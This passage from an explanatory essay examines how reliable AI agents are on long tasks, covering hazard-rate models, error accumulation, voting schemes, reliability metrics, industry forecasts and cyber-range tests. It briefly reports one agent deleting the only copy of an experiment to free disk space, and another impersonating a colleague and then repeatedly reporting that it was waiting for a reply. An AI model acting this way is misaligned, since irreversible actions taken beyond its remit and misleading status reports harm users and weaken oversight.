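A shape κ of 1 gives Ord's rule, in which the hazard stays constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. At 0.6, for example, the hazard eight hours into a task is less than half its value at one hour. Hamilton found that κ was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best recent models and about 0.37 for people. The next month Ord changed his mind, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

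The table gives the horizons of an agent that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks. The last column uses METR's curve with the slope for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 20 seconds |

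A falling hazard improves the agent's chance of success on long tasks. At 48 hours, the chance is 6% with a constant hazard and 20% with a shape of 0.6. But both curves pass through 50% at 12 hours, and the falling-hazard curve drops faster before that point, so it gives a lower chance of success on tasks shorter than 12 hours. A lower shape is therefore worse for anyone who needs high reliability, which the agent can reach only on short tasks.

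The two Weibull shapes and the constant hazard give the same headline figure, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of up to 17. For the agent to complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, its horizon would have to double two and a half times if its hazard is constant, and more than six and a half times if the Weibull shape is 0.6.

METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. When Barry used each curve to predict results on tasks he had left out of the fit, the Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. Curves that agree across the tasks in the collection can still differ widely in the task length at which they predict 99% success.

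### Why nobody measures the 99% horizon

Measuring the horizon directly would take many more tasks. By the rule of three, an agent must complete about 300 independent runs without failing to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. Faulty tasks would also matter more. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, an agent that did everything correctly would appear to succeed only 99% of the time.

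An agent may have no 99% horizon. If it fails 2% of tasks however short they are, its success rate never reaches 99%, and none of the curves in the table allows for this. Barry mentions research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Barry also tried a version of the logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, but chose the ceiling without much evidence.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at about the same pace as each other. That is reasonable if the curves keep their shape as models improve, but a forecaster would still need to estimate the current 99% horizon to use this growth rate.

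### Easy tasks and impossible ones

The hazard can appear to fall during a run even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. It could also fall because the early steps are the risky ones, and an agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools is likely to finish.

Suppose tasks come in two kinds, equally common at every length. An agent has a half-life of 1 hour on the hard kind and 100 hours on the easy kind, and its hazard is constant within each kind.

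| Task length | Hard kind | Easy kind | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 99% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 97% | 52% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 95% | 47% |
| 16 hours | practically 0 | 90% | 45% |

In the last column, success drops quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks in the first few hours and its remaining successes are on easy ones. The levelling off does not mean that the agent grows more dependable after that. Demographers see the same effect in human populations, where the frailest people die first and ageing therefore appears to slow among the survivors.

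METR's results contain a mixture of this kind. METR looked at GPT-5's performance on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed outcomes on the rest. Zhao, citing Nguyen and Fithian, notes that all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases across METR's data. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have done so.

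This limits how much a user gains from trying again. If each attempt at a task near GPT-5's horizon were a coin toss, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But a third of the tasks always fail and the middle third succeed half the time, so six attempts produce a success on only about two-thirds of the tasks. The average horizon also doesn't show that the agent is very reliable on the remaining third. A user who could recognise those two-hour tasks in advance could let the agent do them with little supervision, although its operating domain would be small, as METEO's was.

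Zhao proves that the curve alone establishes little about how the hazard rate changes during a run. If an agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce the entire logistic curve. Claude Opus 4.6 meets this condition, with a ratio of about a tenth. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the hazard rises during a run.

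*BRIDGE* (2026), which infers the length of tasks from how well AI models do on them, gives some further support for the mixture. Its 80% horizon for the best models was about 40 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon of about two hours, which is close to the ratio of 0.32 that constant hazard predicts. This is roughly what to expect if differences in difficulty flatten METR's curve, because *BRIDGE* gives a longer estimated time to tasks that are unusually hard for models. Other differences between the two methods could also explain the ratio.

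Repeated runs can separate the explanations better. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task twice. If its hazard is constant, it should succeed both times as often as it would succeed on one two-hour task of the same kind, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls during a run, two fresh starts are riskier than one two-hour run, so succeeding twice should be as rare as succeeding once on a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours. The comparison still works when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

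Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly falls. For the strongest models in the larger collection, two runs were typically equivalent to one task about 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. But the evidence for a rise is fragile. In the larger collection, it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, although for the five strongest models in the older collection, it remained when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

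### Length as exposure or as difficulty

Both Ord's rule and Hamilton's treat a longer task as a longer exposure to the risk of failure. It may be better to treat length as a sign of difficulty. A problem that takes a mathematician a week is usually harder than one that takes a minute, and someone who can't solve it will still fail even if they make no mistakes in the first hour. On this reading, an agent may be certain to fail from the start, so it makes little sense to ask at which minute it failed. METR itself describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty.

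Nguyen and Fithian use a method from educational testing that gives each task a difficulty and each AI model an ability. They found that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. This fits the view that success depends on a task's difficulty better than the view that longer tasks simply give an agent more time to fail. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of work, one that passed 50% of half-hour tasks would pass 95% of two-minute ones. Difficulty would also explain why the same models always pass some two-hour tasks and always fail others.

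Exposure must still have some effect, because a task like debugging contains more steps when it takes longer, and each step is another chance to go wrong. Zhao's rising hazard could come from errors that make later errors more likely, or from difficulty for AI growing faster than the time people need. METR's results fit either explanation, because METR never runs the same task at two lengths.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If agents fail on long jobs because they have more chances to make a mistake, dividing the job into short pieces and checking each one should help a great deal, as it did for the laundry machine. If one step is beyond the agent's ability, dividing the job only isolates that step, and the agent must become more capable to get past it. Zhao proposes testing agents on the first part of a task, then on progressively longer parts, with repeated runs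 at each length. Researchers could also deliberately insert mistakes and see whether the agent recovers.

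## AI agents: whether errors accumulate or are corrected

Researchers have scored the individual steps of thousands of runs to find out whether agents make more mistakes as they go or fail to repair early ones. A curve of success against task length can't show which is happening. One group also planted mistakes and watched what the models did next.

### Planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure means the model did not carry out a plan it already had. The researchers tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost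 every time. But within fifteen turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong totals rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but wrong totals still lowered their accuracy. Wrong totals may have this effect because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with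 more.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes. The Qwen3 versions that reason first were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning models could also add far longer lists of numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If its steps failed independently, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

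Today's leading agents reason before they act, so this effect probably matters less for them than it did for the simpler models of 2025. But an agent repairing a program has to build on its earlier conclusions, so it can't ignore them.

### Accuracy from the start of a run to the end

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) collected 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. In the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One task was to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with four links, but only 7% of the time with sixteen.

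Part of the fall from 58% to 44% may be one mistake counted many times, rather than the models making more errors. If one early edit to the string is wrong, every later version is wrong too, even if the model applies the remaining edits perfectly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this repeated counting by checking each addition against the model's own previous total. The models Mittal tested are also old, and include Claude 3 Haiku.

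Mittal's forecast for other tasks also needs care. Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step jobs from an average step accuracy of 61%, but 0.61^8 is only 2%. The 42% could be an average over very unequal models and tasks, some of which rarely fail. In that case, the 61% describes none of them, and raising it to the eighth power does not give a valid forecast.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents do as tasks are made longer by adding subtasks. It covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply at a length that depended on the kind of work. In the paper's benchmark, HORIZON, a language model sorted the failures into seven categories. About 72.5% of the failures arose while the agent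 was working, from misread instructions, changes in the environment, bad plans, or earlier mistakes carried forward. The rest came from the agent's design, such as too small a memory or a tendency to forget rules given at the start.

In one of their examples, an agent forgets to leave out deleted records when preparing a table, so every later analysis that uses the table inherits the mistake and gives inflated results. But the 72.5% figure combines inherited mistakes with new ones, so it doesn't show which kind is more common.

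### The first mistake and the next

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, come closer to answering whether errors accumulate or are corrected. They studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through a text terminal, or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The software and terminal runs also had a right-or-wrong label for every step.

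| | Software repair | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent solves the task despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Mistakes come in clusters, but this doesn't prove that one causes the next, because a difficult stretch of a task would also produce several in a row. The planted totals are better evidence that one mistake causes another, although they come from a much simpler task. Rahman's team also had language models judge whether each of 6,967 mistakes was new or followed from an earlier one. The share judged new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that mistakes that follow from earlier ones build up.

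The clusters of wrong steps are short, however. They last 1.7 steps on average if a wrong step is followed by another 40% of the time, and 2.4 steps if this happens 58% of the time. Runs in these two fields averaged about thirty steps, so the agents usually went back to taking sensible steps, but often without repairing the earlier mistake. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct.

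Rahman and colleagues conclude that the main danger in long tasks is that agents rarely catch their first mistake, rather than that they make more mistakes. In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agents never noticed the first one. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

The difference between software and terminal work supports this conclusion. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but usually recovered, because failing tests showed that something was wrong and passing tests confirmed the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less feedback to help them find a repair that worked. This explanation is incomplete, since about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

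Many mistakes are also harmless, so a long task is often not a series system, in which the failure of any one part makes the whole system fail. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found mistakes in 36.9% of successful runs by agents that search for sources and combine them into an answer.

### Two steps and two kinds of correlation

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that positively correlated failures at different steps make long tasks exponentially harder than the product rule predicts. If each step's failure rate is fixed, positive correlation instead makes long tasks easier than the rule predicts, as it does for parts in series.

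| | Second fails after a success | Second fails after a failure | Second fails overall | Both succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 10% | 10% | 10% | 81% | 99% |
| Correlated steps, same overall rates | 5.6% | 50% | 10% | 85% | 95% |
| A failure makes the next likelier | 10% | 50% | 14% | 81% | 95% |

In the middle row, more runs are flawless because failures fall on the same runs. The formula in *Beyond pass@1* gives at most a 79% chance that both steps succeed in this case, but the actual chance is 85%. The same holds for longer tasks if runs with no failures so far are at least as likely to succeed at the next step as runs overall.

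In the last row, a failure raises the risk of another, and nothing offsets that increase. The second step now fails 14% of the time instead of 10%. Both steps still succeed together as often as if they were independent, because the added risk arises only after a failure. But a task that needs only one success fails 5% of the time instead of 1%. Errors that make further errors more likely are therefore most harmful where an agent would otherwise have had a good chance of recovering.

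*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for how such errors could build up over many steps. If the failure rate is q at the first step, and each expected earlier failure adds a fraction c of itself to the rate, then the average failure rate at step t is

q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

With q at 1% and c at 0.02, the rate reaches 7% by step 100. The formula is only an intuition, since nobody has fitted it to data. As in the two-step example, the formula describes the average over all runs. A run with no mistakes so far still has a 1% chance of one at each step, and 37% of runs get through 100 steps without any.

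*Beyond pass@1* doesn't show a general exponential penalty either. Khanal's team ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the standard agent software, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks of two hours or more. To test for a penalty, the team predicted each model's success on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes by treating each task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded 22% of the time, below the predicted 33%. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted, including DeepSeek V3, which succeeded 85% of the time against a predicted 74%. The short and long tasks were different, so some of each gap may come from their difficulty.

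### Noticing a mistake and undoing it

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

A language model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting this mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample excludes every run in which an agent did act and saved the task, so these percentages don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

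An agent that notices a mistake can go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. This would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan or rules the agent was following, so it would have repeated the mistake after restarting. Going back to a checkpoint also doesn't undo anything the agent has already sent outside the system, so an agent that restarts may send the same payment twice.

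Asking an agent to check its own work is less dependable than giving it new information. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A program's tests are valuable because they provide such feedback, although they catch only the faults they cover.

Another method is to let an agent make several complete attempts and keep the best. Rahman's team trained a small model, Scout, to recognise wrong steps and choose among the attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, which removed nearly half of the failures. The gains were smaller on software repair, from 75.6% to 78.0%, and on biological data, from 50.1% to 53.2%. Each attempt needs its own copy of the working environment, because real actions, such as refunding a customer,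 can't be repeated just to choose the best result.

Choosing an attempt only by whether it passed the task could also select a harmful one. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted a large directory that held the only copy of a long experiment, and its run still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three-quarters of them irreversible.

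### A million moves without an error

Correcting mistakes before they spread has worked on at least one very long task. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that erred once in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed the task without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length.

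Each call to the model covered a single move. The model received a general strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

The effect of voting follows from a short argument. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst, that all wrong answers are identical. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes. Suppose the right answer wins after w wrong votes, so that it has w + k votes itself. A particular sequence of this kind has probability

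p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability

p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k)

The original sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k, whatever w is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has such a mirror image, so the odds that voting picks the right answer are

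(p / (1 − p))^k to 1

If single answers are right 99% of the time, the odds that one vote is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds that the winning answer is right to 99^3 to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error if the votes are independent.

| Single answers right | One vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
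|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by 99 in the first row and by 999 in the second. The lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead only one or two votes larger. If p is below one half and the wrong answers agree, voting makes errors more likely.

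The steps also have to be small. If each answer covered many moves, answers would have to match on the whole sequence to count as the same vote, and the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per answer. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting in their test with long lists of numbers, where each answer depended on many additions.

The weakest assumption was that errors were independent, because every vote came from the same model. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two sets of answers shared no mistakes. In the full run, the model made repeated mistakes on some moves, especially when its answers were long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. MAKER discarded long and badly formatted answers, which reduced the shared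 mistakes, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The solution would have failed if the model had reliably favored the wrong answer on even one move.

Ordinary work rarely meets the conditions that made this possible. The model received a known procedure for the puzzle in advance, and a short conventional program could also solve it. The position of the discs is enough to determine the next move, while someone repairing a program may need to know why an earlier repair failed. Votes on moves are easy to count because two moves are either identical or different, like the "yes" and "no" signals in von Neumann's voting machines, but two repairs to a program can look different and both be right. If a step is beyond the model's ability, as some tasks in METR's collection are, most votes may go to a wrong answer.

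Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and their result concerns only carrying it out. They report promising early trials on multiplying large numbers, in which models also divide up the problem themselves. It is still unknown how many important jobs can be divided into steps this small.

### Succeeding every time

A business that gives an agent a task every day needs the agent to succeed every time. For repeated attempts, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60% of attempts. The steady one always passes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while the erratic one has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt.

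| | One attempt | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The erratic agent is better if there is a way to identify a good attempt, as there often is when a program has tests. If every attempt counts, users are better off with the steady agent because they can learn which tasks to give it.

Real agents fall between the two. Khanal and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks for a shop, where it succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, all eight attempts would have succeeded just 2% of the time, so there must have been many tasks that the model nearly always got right. (*Beyond pass@1* prints the 25% as "pass@8", which is the wrong measure.)

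*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), covers more than repeated success. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

| Dimension | What it covers | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | Outcomes still vary a good deal |
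| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most cope with failures and new formats, but rewording still causes trouble |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence is closer to the average success rate, but doesn't always separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the results are | Fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

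They tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because a good average could obscure a rare disaster. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially, while the reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones.

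Agents could still be completing many more tasks than they used to, because the group designed its measures to be independent of accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome is (2s − 1)^2, which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent improves from no successes in five runs to four, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, although it has become far more reliable in the engineers' sense of completing the task. This may help explain why smaller models often scored at least as well on consistency as larger ones.

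The slow progress matters for autonomy because a person can stop checking an agent's work only if its remaining failures are rare enough to accept or easy to foresee. Greater accuracy makes failures rarer but not easier to foresee. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, predate the models of autumn 2026. METR's finding that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week implies that its runs contain fewer uncorrected mistakes for a given length of task, but doesn't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes or corrects more of them.

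## AI agents in paid work and research: forecasts and results

Forecasts about AI agents tend to be for dates only a year or two away, so several of those dates have already passed. These forecasts are harder to score than forecasts about driverless taxis, because people disagree about when a program has taken over a job, while anyone can see whether a car has a driver.

### The year of agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that some AI agents may "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to how much companies produce. Because he wrote "may", strictly no outcome could have proved him wrong. A fairer test is whether, by the end of 2025, some companies were producing noticeably more because agents did work that those companies would otherwise have paid people to do.

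By that test, the forecast failed for office work in general. Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that OpenAI's product chief said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms that year. Companies sold agents for such tasks, but few people used them. Programmers did use agents. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Sales don't measure how much work customers got done, but programmers were clearly giving agents real work.

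In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He said agents lacked too many mental abilities and that it would take "about a decade to work through all of those issues" (quoted in Fortune by Coacci, 2025). He meant an agent that is "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", which is a high standard. The day before he commented on the interview, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, because he uses the word for any model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. Their disagreement about whether agents had arrived could therefore come entirely from their different definitions.

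Karpathy's forecast comes true if managers start to prefer agents to new staff for ordinary jobs in about 2035. It's too early to score the forecast, but it could start to look wrong if agents get close to that standard long before then. OpenAI thinks its own agents have come close.

### An intern by September

In the same month, Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a program that does clearly specified research jobs "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

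A convincing test would give agents a fair sample of such tasks, set the pass mark in advance, and have outsiders judge the results. OpenAI published no pass mark, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company met the goal "according to its own metrics". A program judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

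OpenAI's intern goal can't test whether a system works on its own, because its definition lets people step in when the system fails. It would also be odd to call the goal missed, since "under human direction" allows any amount of help and real interns need help too. The March 2028 goal will be better if OpenAI says beforehand how much help a "true" researcher may have.

### The AI 2027 timetable

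In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made a riskier forecast than Altman or Karpathy. Their month-by-month story about an imaginary AI company includes enough numbers for readers to check it.

| Milestone in the scenario | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but these "struggle to get widespread usage" | Mid-2025 | Correct |
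| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, and 81% by the end of the year |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| The leading company's revenue runs at $18 billion a year | 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI makes progress in algorithms 50% faster | Early 2026 | At the end of 2025, the forecasters put the speed-up about where they had first thought it was in early 2025 |
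| AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to "eclipsing all humans at all tasks" | During 2027 | Not yet due |

In February 2026, two of the forecasters graded their own work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 become 32, so the events predicted for January 2027 would happen at the end of that year. The estimate rises to 75% if each prediction counts equally, rather than each category of prediction. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75% by their usual method.

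The title also misled people about what the forecasters believed. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year, but that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. Those medians have since moved in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a more demanding milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", would probably arrive during 2027.

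A METR report did more than anything else to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. The METR team spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

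*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Outsiders can't easily determine which estimate is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

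The later milestones will also be hard to date, because they are defined by choices that no company has to make. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best ones in the world without AI. Outsiders would have to infer what the company would prefer.

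### Who was too early

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider group of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the progress, as did AI researchers and Todd himself. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

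A forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fits the slow end of that range. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Citing a securities filing, Infobae (October 2026) reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that one company had reached that figure eighteen months after he spoke. The delay of a year is much shorter than those in translation or driverless cars. But writing code is only part of a software engineer's job, and executives' forecasts about cars were off by longer because they promised the whole job.

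### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to testing whole jobs. It uses 240 projects collected from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person eleven and a half hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

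The best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%, in October 2025. The judges found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete pieces in 36%, technical faults such as empty or corrupted files in 18%, and pieces that did not match one another in 15%. Some submissions had several of these faults. An agent might cut a video short, for example, or draw a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A client can't use a set of drawings like that even if each one looks good by itself. Many of these projects are therefore close to a series system, which fails if any one part fails.

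Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were both about 21%.

Successes have multiplied by more than sixteen, but failures have fallen only from 97.5% to 58.7%, about a fifth of a nine. Which change matters more to a user depends on whether they can check the agent's work. Suppose an agency gives every $200 project to the agent first and pays a freelancer only when the agent's work isn't good enough. It avoids the freelancer's fee on 41.3% of projects, saving about $83 per project on average. If running the agent and checking its work cost less than that, the agency should use it. But it still can't send the agent's work to clients unchecked, because more than half would be worse than what they pay for now.

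The index also leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team. A freelancer also has to find clients, clarify vague briefs and revise a first version the client dislikes. The 41.3% covers only the work between a complete brief and a first delivery.

### From never to every time

An average over 240 different projects rises gradually as agents master one kind of project after another. Success on a single long task can change much faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute's hardest network has stronger security and no planted way in, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never beat it.

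Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the hardest network without human help in every run they completed. The institute published the result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The lack of defenders may matter most for how reliably the models succeeded, because an intruder nobody is trying to stop can fail at a step and try again.

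Suppose a job has 40 steps and an agent succeeds at each one 85% of the time. If one failure ends the run, the agent finishes about once in 670 attempts. If it can try each step up to three times, with the same chance each time, it finishes 87% of the time. A modest improvement in how often an agent notices a failure and tries something else can therefore look like a sudden new ability. It's also possible that the task contained one step that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do at all and its successors could.

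Success in "every completed run" is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. But anyone who had looked only at whether GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded would have seen it fail every time and had no warning of the change. Measuring how far it got in each run would have been more useful.

### Who does the research

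The figures on AI research seem to contradict one another. Agents write nearly all of Anthropic's code but do badly when asked for a new idea.

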